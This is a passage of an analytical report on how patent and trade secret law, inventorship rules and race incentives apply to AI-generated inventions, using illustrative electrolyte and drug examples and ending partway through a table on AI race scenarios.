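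But the agents were expensive to build, and a company might not have built them if nobody could patent what they found. De Rassenfosse and colleagues suggest treating the system and all its discoveries as one "mega invention" that costs a lot to create and very little to extend. If each discovery can have its own patent, a more productive system earns more protection, which seems roughly fair. The total reward could still far exceed what was needed to get the system built, and they leave open whether the need to encourage building such systems justifies patents.

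General-purpose labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably build their models even if no one could patent the discoveries, because they also sell access to the models for work like writing software and drafting letters. A company that builds a system only to find new drugs has no such income, and whether it would build the system without patents is still an open question.

De Rassenfosse (2026) argues in *Patents after the Invention Machine* that the debate over whether a machine can be an inventor misses the main change, which is that candidate inventions have become cheap. A patent on an invention that would have appeared anyway gives its owner a windfall. Customers pay more and competitors stay out, while society gets nothing extra in return. He is more worried about losing patents in industries such as pharmaceuticals, where turning an idea into a product is still expensive.

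The human-inventor rule depends on who conceived an invention, regardless of what it costs to bring to market. It bars a patent on an AI-generated cancer drug just as it does on Thaler's food container, which was probably much cheaper to commercialize. Some cheap inventions may be denied patents for another reason, if patent offices come to treat whatever a skilled person with AI could find as obvious.

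### Paying for development

Development cost covers the work between having an idea and selling a product, such as refining the design, building up production and, for a drug, proving that it is safe and effective. Most of this work remains after an AI system suggests a compound.

De Rassenfosse and colleagues explain the difficulty as a "free-good problem". A free good is one that people can use without giving anything up, such as air. Nobody can sell ordinary air, but a start-up called Swissbreeze sells cans of Swiss mountain air, which makes sense only for customers in polluted cities, where fresh air is scarce. Selling an invention also depends on scarcity. If everyone is free to make the electrolyte, the first company to develop it pays for years of testing, only for a competitor to copy the result.

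Those who argue that AI-made inventions need patents to reach the market rely mainly on the American government's experience with its own inventions. Before 1980 the government kept the patents on much of the research it funded and licensed them only non-exclusively, so a company that developed an invention could not stop others from licensing it too. Companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, compared with 25–30% where the government had let companies keep the patents. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 then allowed universities to patent federally funded inventions and license them exclusively, and university patenting and licensing revenue rose.

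This evidence supports the argument but doesn't prove it. Companies probably asked to keep the patents they already expected to make money from, which would explain part of the gap. Universities can also earn more from licensing without more inventions reaching the public.

The problem is worse for inventors who don't make products. A battery maker that discovers the electrolyte can start selling batteries before anyone else, but an AI lab has to find a battery maker first. Once the lab has described the compound, the battery maker may be able to use it without paying. Confidentiality agreements help only with companies willing to sign them. De Rassenfosse and colleagues expect AI to widen this split between inventing and manufacturing, because building an AI system that invents and running a factory take very different skills.

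They call their overall argument an "uneasy case" for allowing patents on AI-generated inventions. They admit that they cannot say definitively that the benefits outweigh the limits patents put on competition and access.

### The electrolyte in numbers

A simple calculation, with illustrative figures and ignoring interest, shows how much depends on development cost. Suppose that finding the electrolyte costs $1m and developing it costs $200m, all of which the company must spend before it learns whether the battery works. The chance of success is 50%. A working battery earns $100m a year while the company is the only seller, and nothing once copies arrive. With a patent, the company is the only seller for ten years. Without one, rivals take two years to copy the compound.

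| Development cost | Exclusive years | Expected profit from sales | Total cost | Expected gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200m | 10 | $500m | $201m | $299m gain |
| $200m | 5 | $250m | $201m | $49m gain |
| $200m | 2 | $100m | $201m | $101m loss |
| $20m | 10 | $500m | $21m | $479m gain |
| $20m | 2 | $100m | $21m | $79m gain |

When development costs $200m, the company develops the compound only if it can get a patent. It needs just over four years of exclusivity to break even. Cheap discovery hardly changes this, since the company would have needed five years if human chemists had spent $50m finding the compound.

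When development costs $20m, the company goes ahead with or without a patent, since about five months of exclusive sales would cover its costs. A patent would add $400m to its expected gain, which is the windfall that de Rassenfosse describes.

A doubtful patent may also be enough for a company to go ahead. Suppose the company names a chemist as the inventor and fears that a court will cancel the patent, letting rivals in after two years. On the $200m figures, it should still go ahead if it thinks the patent has slightly more than a one-in-four chance of surviving. A cautious company would want better odds, but uncertainty about inventorship is much less damaging than having no patent.

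Drugs have another form of protection. Since 1984 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has given new chemical entities five years of exclusivity, as Budish, Durvasula and colleagues explain in *Missing Markets for Innovation* (2025). The FDA grants it based on the drug, regardless of who invented it, and enforces it by refusing to approve competing versions. A drug with the same costs and profits as the electrolyte would therefore have an expected gain of $49m even without a patent. Rentosertib, Insilico's lung drug, could probably rely on this protection in the United States if a court cancelled its patents.

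The drug would lose $1m if its odds of success were 40% instead of 50%, and most drugs that enter clinical trials fail. The electrolyte has no equivalent protection, because no agency keeps competing battery materials off the market.

### New uses for old drugs

Budish and colleagues' study of new uses for existing drugs provides the best evidence on what happens when development is expensive and copying is easy. The FDA approved metformin for diabetes in 1995, and cheap generics arrived in 2002. Cancer specialists then found signs that it might also treat or prevent cancer. A company that paid for a large trial could probably have patented that use, but doctors could in practice still have prescribed the generic. The company could not have known which patients were taking it for cancer, and it would have been reluctant to sue them. No company funded such a trial, and it is still unclear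 whether metformin works against cancer.

In a model by Budish and colleagues, a company estimates how long it could be the only seller under secrecy and under a patent, and chooses whichever is longer. If both come to zero, no private company will invest, which they call a "missing market". Longer or broader patents don't help in that case, because the company cannot get a patent or cannot enforce one. If the law excludes an AI-generated invention from patents, private investment in it would depend on secrecy.

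They tested the idea on 990 drugs that the FDA first approved between 1985 and 2014. Until generics arrive, the original maker sells every pill and profits from any new use it develops, but afterward it earns almost nothing from a new use. They estimated when each drug lost its exclusive market as the earlier of the first generic's approval and the expiry of the last patent or regulatory protection.

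Approvals for new uses peaked ten years before a drug's protection ended, when about 7% of the drugs gained at least one in the year, and fell to almost zero once protection had ended. Of the 511 new uses in the data, all but 23 (about 95%) won approval before then.

Two further tests suggest that scientists had not run out of new uses by then, and that companies had not hurried to finish them all in time. Companies patent a drug early, so one that needs long trials reaches the market with fewer years left on its patent. Drugs gained about 0.02 more new uses, on average, for each additional year left, compared with an average of 0.52 per drug. This test assumes that the length of a drug's trials is unrelated to how many other diseases it could treat, which is plausible but hard to check.

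The second test looked at pills that combine an old drug with another one. A combination pill gets its own protection, so companies can still profit from developing one after generic versions of the old drug appear. The chance of an approval for such a combination more than doubled in the year that protection on the original drug ended. Publicly funded papers on the drugs continued at about ten a year per drug while privately funded ones declined, so scientists were apparently still interested after companies had stopped paying for research.

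Budish and colleagues estimate that 5 to 20 more years of enforceable protection would have produced 200 to 800 additional uses across roughly 2,000 drugs. They value these uses at $2.5 trillion to $10 trillion, assuming each is worth $0.5 billion a year, and offer these figures only to give a sense of scale.

The comparison with AI-generated inventions has limits. Generic manufacturers were already making metformin when the idea of using it against cancer arose, so a company that proved the idea would have had no head start, whereas rivals would need time to analyse a new electrolyte and learn to make it. The study also covers only drugs, which need expensive trials, so it provides little evidence about inventions that are cheap to develop. It measured what happens when companies cannot enforce their patents at all, but a company that uses AI can usually still get a patent by naming a chemist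 as the inventor, and that patent may survive a legal challenge.

The study applies more directly when AI finds a new use for an old drug. Budish and colleagues warn that the problem may be growing because better screening and health data make such uses cheaper to find. Once generics are on sale, a patent on the new use is nearly worthless whether a person or an AI found that use, so changing the inventorship rule would not help.

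Governments can fill this kind of gap by paying for trials directly or by promising a prize for success. In the electrolyte example, a prize of just over $202m, paid only if the battery works, would turn the company's expected loss without a patent into a small gain. But the government would have to know the costs and the odds of success to set the right amount.

### Whether the rule discourages companies from using AI

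The inventorship rule could also affect whether the company uses AI to find the compound in the first place. *Intellectual Property Protection for AI-Generated Output* (Döttling, Emery and Zhao, 2026) models a company that chooses how much to rely on AI and how much on people. Whether it gets protection depends on a "noisy signal" of how much the people contributed.

In the model, a strict rule can stop companies from using AI. Suppose chemists could find the same electrolyte for $50m, and developing it would cost another $200m. With a ten-year patent, the company's expected gain would be $250m, compared with a loss of $101m if it used AI and got no patent. It would therefore pay the chemists 50 times the cost of the AI search to have a human inventor.

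Cheap AI can also weaken the case for offering patents at all. If development costs only $20m, the company would develop the AI's compound without a patent. If society still offered patents, but only for human inventions, the company would prefer to use its chemists, with an expected gain of $430m against $79m from using the AI. The patent system would then subsidise human research, which Döttling and colleagues think could be worthwhile if society values human involvement for its own sake.

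*AI, Innovation, and the Fight Over Intellectual Property* (Purdue's Daniels School of Business, 2026), a summary of the model for a general audience, predicts different outcomes for copyright and patents. People value human involvement in music and books, so strict copyright rules may survive. They mostly care about the quality of patentable inventions, and better AI may make patents unnecessary.

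The prediction about patents holds only if AI also makes development cheap. The summary's example of an invention that might lose protection is a vaccine, and vaccines need expensive clinical trials even if they are cheap to design.

The rule is also unlikely to drive many companies away from AI at present, because a company can use agents for the search and name a chemist as the inventor, and the USPTO will rarely question it. Companies would have more reason to use chemists instead if courts began invalidating such patents.

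### When a rival finds something better

A patent on a new electrolyte stops rivals from copying it, but doesn't stop their AI agents from finding a different compound that works better. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models this threat. In the model, companies invent by combining existing ideas. Combining distant ideas fails more often than combining closely related ones, but brings larger improvements. A company that succeeds holds a monopoly until another company's invention replaces its own.

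In this model, AI encourages ambitious research by making distant ideas easier to combine, but it also helps everyone else invent faster, which shortens the monopoly that pays for that research. The value of a monopoly equals its yearly profit divided by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which rivals replace it. With a yearly profit of $100m and an interest rate of 5%, a monopoly that lasts ten years on average is worth about $667m, and one that lasts two years on average is worth about $182m. At even odds of success, the two-year monopoly would not cover the $201m cost of the electrolyte, even with a valid patent.

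In the main simulation, companies become more ambitious until AI does about 80% of research tasks, then shift back toward smaller improvements. Under other assumptions, the shift begins at about 25%, and the growth of knowledge starts to slow at about 70%. These percentages come from the parameters the researchers chose and are not forecasts. More automation makes companies less ambitious in the model only if ambitious discoveries are assumed to open up more opportunities for rivals.

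Bazzichi and colleagues suggest that stronger and longer protection could encourage more radical research. But their model has no patent term or copying, and a monopoly ends only when someone invents something better. A longer patent on the electrolyte would not prevent a better compound from replacing it. A broader patent might, if it also covered the better compound, but it could then keep the improvement off the market.

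## Choosing between a patent and secrecy

A lab can keep its electrolyte formula as a trade secret whether or not it can show that a person conceived it. Whether secrecy is better than a patent depends mainly on how likely the patent is to survive a challenge and how long the lab could keep the formula from its rivals.

### Why a trade secret needs no inventor

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others who could profit from it do not know it and could not readily discover it by proper means. The definition does not mention an inventor. The owner is the "person or entity" with rightful title, so a company can own a secret without an assignment from a chemist.

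The European Union's directive on trade secrets is simpler still, defining the holder as any natural or legal person who lawfully controls the secret (EU Monitor). A lab that keeps its formula on its own servers would seem to qualify. The American definition refers to title but doesn't specify who first gets title to information that no person created.

In *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, the law professor John Sprankling proposes filling that gap by giving the secret to the company that owns and runs the AI system. If a customer finds something with a publicly available system, he would give the secret to the customer, because the system's owner usually doesn't know about the discovery. The main labs' terms of service lead to the same result.

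Sprankling also argues that the usual objection to patents on AI output doesn't apply to trade secrets. A patent lets one company stop everyone else from using an invention that no human devised, but a trade secret leaves others free to find the same thing. A rule that protected only human-made secrets would also be unworkable. Companies don't register trade secrets, so no official could ask where one came from, and a company could easily lie about its origin.

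When Sprankling wrote, nobody had sued over the theft of an AI-generated secret, so the argument relies on the wording and purpose of the statutes. The wording supports it strongly, because the rulings that require a human inventor depended on words like "individual", which the trade secret statutes do not use to describe a secret's creator.

The second condition could still be a problem, because information that rivals could readily find by proper means is not a trade secret. Courts judge this by the time, effort and expense a rival would need. Sprankling expects they will start considering what an AI system could find. In an older case, a court protected a fireworks company's list of likely customers partly because the company had spent hundreds of hours on cold calls. An AI system might now compile such a list quickly, and a competitor's system might produce the same one.

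Under that test, a lab that got its electrolyte from a public model with a one-line prompt might have no trade secret, and so no claim even against someone who stole it. A private model or a long, unusual prompt would strengthen the lab's position. Laboratory work would too, because a rival who received the same formula would still have to make and test the compound to learn what it was worth.

### What secrecy does not stop

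Trade secret law gives the lab a claim against people who obtain the formula by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of confidence. Under the American statute, improper means do not include reverse engineering or independent derivation. European law also allows independent discovery and lets people take apart or test a product they acquired lawfully, according to EUR-Lex's *EU rules on protecting trade secrets*. A rival could therefore buy the battery, analyse its electrolyte and start making the same one.

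American courts have occasionally treated a lawful method of obtaining a trade secret as improper. One appeals court did so when photographs of an unfinished DuPont factory were taken from an aeroplane. Another considered a bot that had copied more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. It said that using a bot to collect more than a person could by hand might be improper, but did not decide the question.

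Sprankling thinks courts will accept AI as a proper means when it pieces a secret together from many public sources. If so, a rival's AI agents could lawfully work out the formula from the lab's purchase orders, sales documents and conference talks. Anyone who finds a secret lawfully may publish it, which ends protection for everyone. A rival battery maker would gain little from publishing, but someone who doesn't make batteries might demand money to stay quiet. US state laws differ on whether such a demand is extortion.

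A rival could patent the compound, which would be worse for the lab. Lemley (2025) explains in *Where Are All the Prior Art Users in Patent Cases?* that one company's secret use of an invention does not prevent another company from patenting it. The rival could then sue the lab for using a compound that the lab found first. But the rival's patent also needs a human inventor, so the lab could challenge it if the rival's AI agents did all the work.

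The lab also cannot use the compound secretly for years and file for a patent only when rivals get close, because an inventor's own secret commercial use bars a later patent once the one-year grace period has passed. In a 1946 ruling that Lemley quotes, the court held that an inventor "must content himself with either secrecy, or legal monopoly". If the lab does file, publication of the application ends the secret even if the office later refuses the patent.

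### The rights of prior users

Since 2011, U.S. law has given some protection to a company that was already using an invention when a rival patented it. Section 273 of Title 35 of the U.S. Code applies if the company used the invention commercially in the United States, in good faith, at least a year before the rival filed. If the rival publicly disclosed the invention before filing, the year is generally counted back from that disclosure. The company must prove its use by clear and convincing evidence. The rival's patent remains valid against everyone else.

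The prior commercial use defense covers processes, as well as machines and materials used in a manufacturing or other commercial process. A secret training method that a lab uses to build models for sale seems to fit. An electrolyte sold inside a battery fits less well, but the lab may not need the defense after sales begin, because a battery on open sale is probably prior art against a later patent application. The lab is most exposed to someone else's patent during the years of testing before the first sale. The statute counts time in a regulator's safety review as commercial use, which could help a drug company, but battery materials do not normally go through such a review.

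The one-year rule makes the defense weak in a fast-moving field. A lab that has used a training method for eight months when a rival files has no defense, however well it documented its work. A lab that does qualify cannot sell the defense separately from the business it belongs to, and a buyer of that business can rely on it only at sites where the invention was already in use.

Few companies have succeeded with the prior-use defense. Lemley found 46 American decisions citing the statute by autumn 2024, but only four ruled on a claim of prior use and only one accepted it. In that case, the court refused a preliminary injunction against a company whose product had been materially the same for at least two years before the patent filing. In another case, the defense failed because the defendant had used only a pump, one component of the patented invention. Lemley had expected more cases because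 simultaneous invention is common, and he attributes the shortage mostly to the limits Congress put on the defense.

Many other countries have some version of this right, including Germany, Japan, China and Britain. A lab that plans to operate in several countries would need to qualify separately in each.

### An illustrative model

A simple model with illustrative figures shows how these risks compare. Suppose the electrolyte earns P = $100m a year while the lab is the only seller, and nothing afterward. The lab discounts future income at r = 10% a year.

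With a patent, the lab is the only seller for T = 17 years, which allows three years between filing and the first sale. The patent survives a challenge with probability q. Adding up the discounted profits gives

value of the patent = qP(1 − e^(−rT)) / r.

With a secret there is no fixed term, but each year the lab runs a risk h of losing it through a leak, reverse engineering or a rival's discovery. The chance that the secret has lasted t years is e^(−ht), so the risk of loss works like an extra discount rate:

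value of the secret = P / (r + h).

| | Secret lasts 20 years on average (h = 0.05), worth $667m | Secret lasts 2 years on average (h = 0.5), worth $167m |
|---|---|---|
| Patent with a 90% chance of surviving (q = 0.9), worth $736m | Patent better by $69m | Patent better by $569m |
| Patent with a 50% chance of surviving (q = 0.5), worth $409m | Secret better by $258m | Patent better by $242m |

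Doubt about inventorship favors secrecy because it lowers q, the chance that a patent survives. Rivals with equally capable AI raise h, the rate at which secrets are lost, which favors patenting. If a secret would last 20 years on average, the lab should file only if the patent has at least an 82% chance of surviving. If the secret would last two years, a 20% chance is enough.

The two risks probably rise together, because the less a person contributed to the electrolyte, the weaker the patent and the more easily a rival's agents could repeat the search. If a one-line prompt produced the compound and every large battery maker has a similar model, secrecy might last only a couple of years. The lab would then do better to name a chemist and file a patent with even odds of surviving. This weakens the prediction that the human-inventor rule will push AI-generated inventions into secrecy. The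 prediction holds best for inventions that are hard to copy, or for labs that won't name a person as inventor when no one qualifies.

The model somewhat undervalues patents because it treats a patent that a court later cancels as worthless from the start, though the owner may earn monopoly profits for years before then. The model also underestimates the danger of a rival's patent, which could end the lab's monopoly and force it to stop making the compound.

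### Compounds and hidden methods

How long a secret lasts depends heavily on what customers can examine. Any rival can buy the battery and get a sample of the electrolyte, so a patent probably protects the formula better than secrecy. A cheaper way of making the compound may leave no trace in the battery. The lab could patent the compound and keep that method secret, provided the patent still describes some way for a skilled person to make the compound.

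Survey evidence fits this distinction, though it is old. *The Reward and Contract Theories of Patents* (Klein, 2021) reports a survey of more than 1,000 American manufacturers, published in 2000, in which 51% considered secrecy effective for protecting new products and 34.8% considered patents effective. For new processes, the figures were 50.6% for secrecy and 23.3% for patents.

Manufacturers still patent, and 81.8% of those surveyed gave blocking competitors as one of their reasons. Klein builds a model around this motive. A patent brings licence fees from later inventors who build on the invention, but secrecy is better at preventing imitation. Companies with small improvements choose patents because the fees make up for the extra copying, while those with large improvements choose secrecy because they have more monopoly profit to lose. If the model is right, a lab with an exceptional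 training method would be especially likely to keep it secret.

Secrecy also suits training methods because patent infringement would be hard to detect. A rival could read the patent and use the method inside its own data centre, where the owner could not see it, and it would be hard to prove from a model's answers which method had trained it. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, describes a similar difficulty with stolen secrets, since even the developers of large models cannot fully explain how they work. A patent on a training method might therefore help rivals more than it protects the owner.

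Secrecy can also protect things that patents cannot, such as the lab's list of the 39 compounds, out of 40 tested, that failed. That list would save a competitor time and money. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) warn that AI scientists trained on similar data may pursue the same dead ends if nobody shares such results. They add that a market for failed results is hard to run because a buyer cannot judge the information without seeing it, and has no reason to pay after seeing it.

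### Whether secrecy slows later inventors

When a lab keeps a method secret, other inventors lose the chance to build on it. Economists struggle to measure this loss because secret inventions rarely appear in data. Inventions covered by the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, an American national security law, are an exception. The patent office can order an applicant not to disclose an invention, then publish the patent after lifting the order.

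de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under such orders. Nobody could cite an invention while it was secret, so the researchers looked one step back, at the older public patents on which it had built. If secrecy cuts off a line of research, later inventors should also make less use of its starting point.

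They compared 1,313 of these older patents with 3,176 others whose follow-up inventions had become public in the normal way. They matched the two groups by technology, application year and whether the owner was American or foreign. They also matched them by the number of citations received up to the year of the secrecy order, so the patents looked equally promising until then.

While the orders were in force, the older patents led to about 40% fewer follow-on inventions than the comparison group. The shortfall continued after the government lifted the orders, which suggests that some inventions never happened. It also appeared among companies outside the defense industry and when the researchers measured similarity between patent texts instead of counting citations.

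The 40% figure is probably too high for most trade secrets. Inventors under these orders risked up to two years in prison for disclosing anything material, while a company with a trade secret can sell its product and let customers learn from it. The figure applies better to a hidden training method than to an electrolyte that rivals can analyse. The government also did not choose inventions at random, and matching can correct only for differences that appear in the records.

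An earlier study by Gross (2022), which de Rassenfosse et al. summarise, used the mass secrecy program of the Second World War and found that patents kept secret for longer were less likely to be cited later. Gross compared longer periods of secrecy with shorter ones, so the study doesn't measure the effect of secrecy against immediate disclosure. Military technology was also advancing unusually fast, which makes the result hard to apply in peacetime.

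Other researchers have studied the effect of making patents easier to consult. Before the internet, inventors far from the patent office had difficulty reading them, and from 1975 the office expanded a network of regional patent libraries. *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2021) found that local patenting rose by 8–20% after a library opened, relative to similar regions. The effect was stronger in technologies whose patents were more informative, and inventors drew more on ideas from outside their region. An earlier version (2018) reported that the boost disappeared after the internet arrived, as expected if it came from access to the documents.

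A third kind of evidence comes from a 1999 American law that introduced publication 18 months after filing. The USPTO had previously published patents only when it granted them, so the law brought publication forward by about two years on average. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu compared American patents with their European "twins", which cover the same inventions and had always become public at 18 months. In a summary for CEPR, a network of economists, they report that citations to the American patents rose by nearly 15% relative to the twins and that the time to the first citation fell by 25%. Companies in the most affected technologies also increased their research spending.

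The researchers regard these estimates as a lower bound because anyone could already read the European version. Like the library study, their study measures the benefit of reading patents sooner or more easily, for inventions that would have been patented anyway. It doesn't show how much the public loses when a company never files for a patent.

### How much inventors learn from patents

Some scholars doubt that patents do much to spread research. CEPR's summary quotes the legal scholar Benjamin Roin, who wrote in 2005 that patent disclosures "play an insignificant role" in doing so. The rise in citations after 1999 is evidence against that view, but Boot and Vladimirov (2024), in *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy*, describe the overall findings on the 18-month rule as very mixed. One study found no effect on innovation.

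Boot and Vladimirov's own study suggests that counting patents can mislead. After 1999, the companies most affected by the rule discussed cooperation more in their annual reports and earned higher profit margins, and the share of patents on minor improvements rose substantially. The researchers' explanation is that published applications let rivals see what each other is doing and avoid competing directly. Companies with moderately attractive prospects for a breakthrough patented less and relied more on secrecy. The number of patents could therefore rise while the number of ambitious projects falls.

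There is also an old objection that if companies patent what rivals would soon have worked out and hide the rest, the public gives up years of competition for information it would have had anyway. Klein traces this complaint to 1863, when a critic accused inventors of keeping their best innovations and giving the state the worse ones. A patent on the electrolyte, for example, would teach battery makers little that they could not learn from the battery. Disclosing the hidden manufacturing method would teach them more, but the lab has less reason to patent it.

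AI may make published patents more useful to competitors. In *The Patent Disclosure Trap* (October 2026), Quinn, a patent lawyer, warned that AI could weaken the economic foundation of drug discovery. The concern is that a rival's agents could read an application on the day it appears, learn which part of a molecule matters and search for a similar one that the patent does not cover.

Suppose, in the illustrative model, that disclosure gives rivals a 10% chance each year of finding a substitute that takes the market. With discounting, the patent's expected profits then shrink at a rate of 20% a year, and a patent with a 90% chance of surviving falls in value from $736m to $435m. A secret that would last 20 years on average becomes clearly better, at $667m, even though nobody doubts who the inventor was. A secret that would last only two years is still worse than the patent, because rivals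 would have found the compound quickly without the application.

### An open commons or more opacity

Tomašev and colleagues see two possible results if patent offices refuse to protect AI-generated discoveries. The discoveries could enter the public domain for everyone to use, or companies with enough money to develop them could keep them as trade secrets, leaving less for others to learn from. The researchers do not predict which effect would be larger.

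Unpatentable discoveries seem likely to enter the public domain in some fields and stay secret in others. A compound probably enters the public domain soon after it goes on sale, whereas a manufacturing or training method can stay secret for years. Sprankling doubts that much would enter the public domain voluntarily, because neither an AI system nor its owner would normally have a reason to publicise valuable information. But an owner may publish a discovery to stop a rival from patenting it, which makes sense for a lab that has no human inventor to name and expects its secret to leak soon.

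Tomašev and colleagues suggest a way to trade discoveries without making them public. A lab would issue a digital token for a secret, and a physical laboratory that bought the token would automatically enter a confidentiality and commercialisation agreement. This would make it easier to sell a secret to a company that can develop it, but the token wouldn't bind a rival who made the same discovery independently. Buyers would also still have to pay for information they had not seen.

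### What the labs do

Outsiders have little evidence of how labs choose between patents and secrecy. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so at the end of 2026 most applications labs have filed since the middle of 2025 are still unpublished. Even a full count of applications would not show how many discoveries a lab had kept secret, and scientific papers have the same limitation.

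Lawsuits are more revealing, since a company must claim to have secrets in order to sue over them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had waged a campaign to obtain xAI's trade secrets. According to Claims Journal's *Musk’s xAI Accuses Rival OpenAI of Stealing Trade Secrets* (2025), xAI said it discovered the campaign while investigating a former engineer, whom it sued separately for allegedly taking confidential information to OpenAI.

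Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret case against OpenAI in February 2026, with permission to amend it. She wrote that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI", only to eight employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). In August, xAI asked a federal appeals court to revive the suit, arguing that Lin had misapplied the trade secret statute, according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026). If the ruling stands, a lab will need evidence of misconduct by the new employer, not just a series of departures. Staff who change jobs may be a larger threat to a secret training method than reverse engineering.

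xAI has also resisted publishing information about its training data. It challenged a California law, in force since January 2026, that requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level description of that data, as Hattingh (2026), in *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, explains. A court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, according to Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*.

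Rivals may also be able to learn a lab's methods from its product. In distillation, a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek's employees. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* reports that Tishler, a trade secret lawyer at the firm, told the newspaper in June 2026 that it was unclear whether distillation was illegal.

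The law is uncertain because studying a product's answers resembles reverse engineering, which is lawful, but opening accounts under false pretences could count as misrepresentation, which the American statute lists as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. The insurance case about the bot would support the labs, since 16 million exchanges are far more than a person could collect by hand.

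These disputes show that labs value secrecy, but not that they chose it because of the human-inventor rule. Wright, a law student writing for a technology law journal, argues that much of an AI company's advantage, such as its training data and tuning methods, is hard to patent whether a person or an AI devised it, and that the technology may be obsolete before the patent office decides. Labs would probably keep such things secret even if they could name an AI system as the inventor.

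Any effect of the rule should be easier to see in new drugs and materials, which a lab could ordinarily patent if a person conceived them. Researchers could compare how often labs apply for patents on compounds found by their AI agents and on those found by their chemists, but they would need the labs' internal records.

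## Whether ownership rules make labs race

A lab that expects a rival to find the same electrolyte has a reason to hurry, whether it plans to patent the compound or keep it secret. How much it hurries depends on how much more the first lab gains than the others. Ownership rules change that difference, so in principle they can speed a race up or slow it down.

### The gap between first and second

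Economists often treat a race as a contest in which a competitor's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) credit this kind of contest to Gordon Tullock's 1980 work.

Suppose the winner gets W and every loser gets L, so the gap is G = W − L. If a lab spends x while its rivals together spend R, it can expect

L + Gx/(x + R) − x.

The lab stops at the point where one more dollar of spending brings in exactly one more dollar of expected winnings, which means GR/(x + R)² = 1. With n equal labs, R = (n − 1)x, and the condition reduces to

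x = G(n − 1)/n².

If two labs compete and the winner gets 100 while the loser gets nothing, each lab spends 25. If the loser still gets 50, each spends 12.5. Spending depends only on the gap between what the winner and the loser get, so labs spend no more when the winner gets 1,000 and the loser 900 than when the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing. Adding rivals makes each lab spend less but raises the total. Ten labs competing for a prize of 100, with nothing for the losers, would spend 9 each, or 90 in total.

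The formula assumes that one lab always wins, however little the labs spend. With no gap, no lab would spend anything, and in reality nobody would find the compound. A smaller gap therefore reduces duplicated work but can also leave the compound undiscovered.

### What patents, secrecy and publication do to the gap

These illustrative figures are for two labs searching for the same electrolyte.

| Rule | First lab gets | Second lab gets | Gap | Each lab spends |
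|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive patent for the first to file | 100 | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| Patent, but the second to file has a 20% chance of proving that it invented first | 80 | 20 | 60 | 15 |
| Secret that the second lab later finds for itself | 70 | 20 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Immediate publication | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

An exclusive patent creates the widest gap between the first lab's reward and the second's, because the second lab cannot sell the compound even if it found it independently. The old American system favored whoever invented first, so a lab that filed second could still get the patent. Under first-to-file rules, filing a day earlier can decide who gets it. Secrecy narrows the gap because it does not stop independent discovery, and publication closes it, apart from any reputation the first lab gains.

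If the human-inventor rule stops a lab from patenting what its agents find, the lab moves from the first row to the third or fourth and has less reason to race for that discovery. It may still hurry to get a period with the market to itself, but that reward is smaller than a patent.

Training methods may be an exception. Infringement is so hard to detect that a patent might give the first lab only a small lead, and that lead could grow if the rule pushed the lab to keep the method secret. But labs would probably keep their best methods secret anyway.

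### Models of the AI race

Several recent models describe the race to build the most capable AI, in which a catastrophe would hit every competitor. They cover AI development as a whole and leave out inventorship. The winner gains commercial or strategic leadership, and patents would be at most a small part of that.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) assumes two players, a payoff of almost nothing for second place, and a catastrophe that does the same harm to both players whoever causes it. Each player compares deploying first with letting the other go first, and the catastrophe cancels out because it appears on both sides of that comparison.

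Suppose a new system has a 50% chance of working. If it works, the leader gets 100 and the follower nothing, and if it fails, each loses 300. The leader can expect to lose 100 and the follower 150, so each would rather lead, although both would be better off if neither deployed. If a failure lost each of them 3,000, leading would still be better by 50. Sharing the prize would reduce that advantage. If the leader got 60 and the follower 40, leading would be better by only 10. Tan recommends prize-sharing, along with legal liability for unsafe deployment.

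The result depends on the assumption that the rival will go ahead anyway. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) relax this assumption in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms watch each other's progress and can pause or resume at any time. Danger begins when the leading firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. When the danger is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels they may race or hold back together, and at high levels racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium.

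Suppose a firm's profit grows by 40% a year when it races and shrinks by 30% a year when its rival races, so racing together adds about 10% a year to both. If the safety threshold moves at half the firms' top speed, keeping pace with it lowers their growth by about 5 percentage points a year. Both then do better by holding back if racing carries more than roughly a 5% annual risk of disaster. Either firm might still be tempted to pull ahead alone, especially if it can hide its progress until deployment. *Racing to Ruin* similarly finds that if a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, both may race forever.

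*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to the contest formula. In it, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. Every lab that survives keeps a basic value, and one of them also wins an extra prize, the gap G, worth three times as much. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the prize.

| Gan's scenario | Time to reach AI that surpasses top human scientists | Probability of catastrophe |
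|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early matters half as much | 29 months | 49% |
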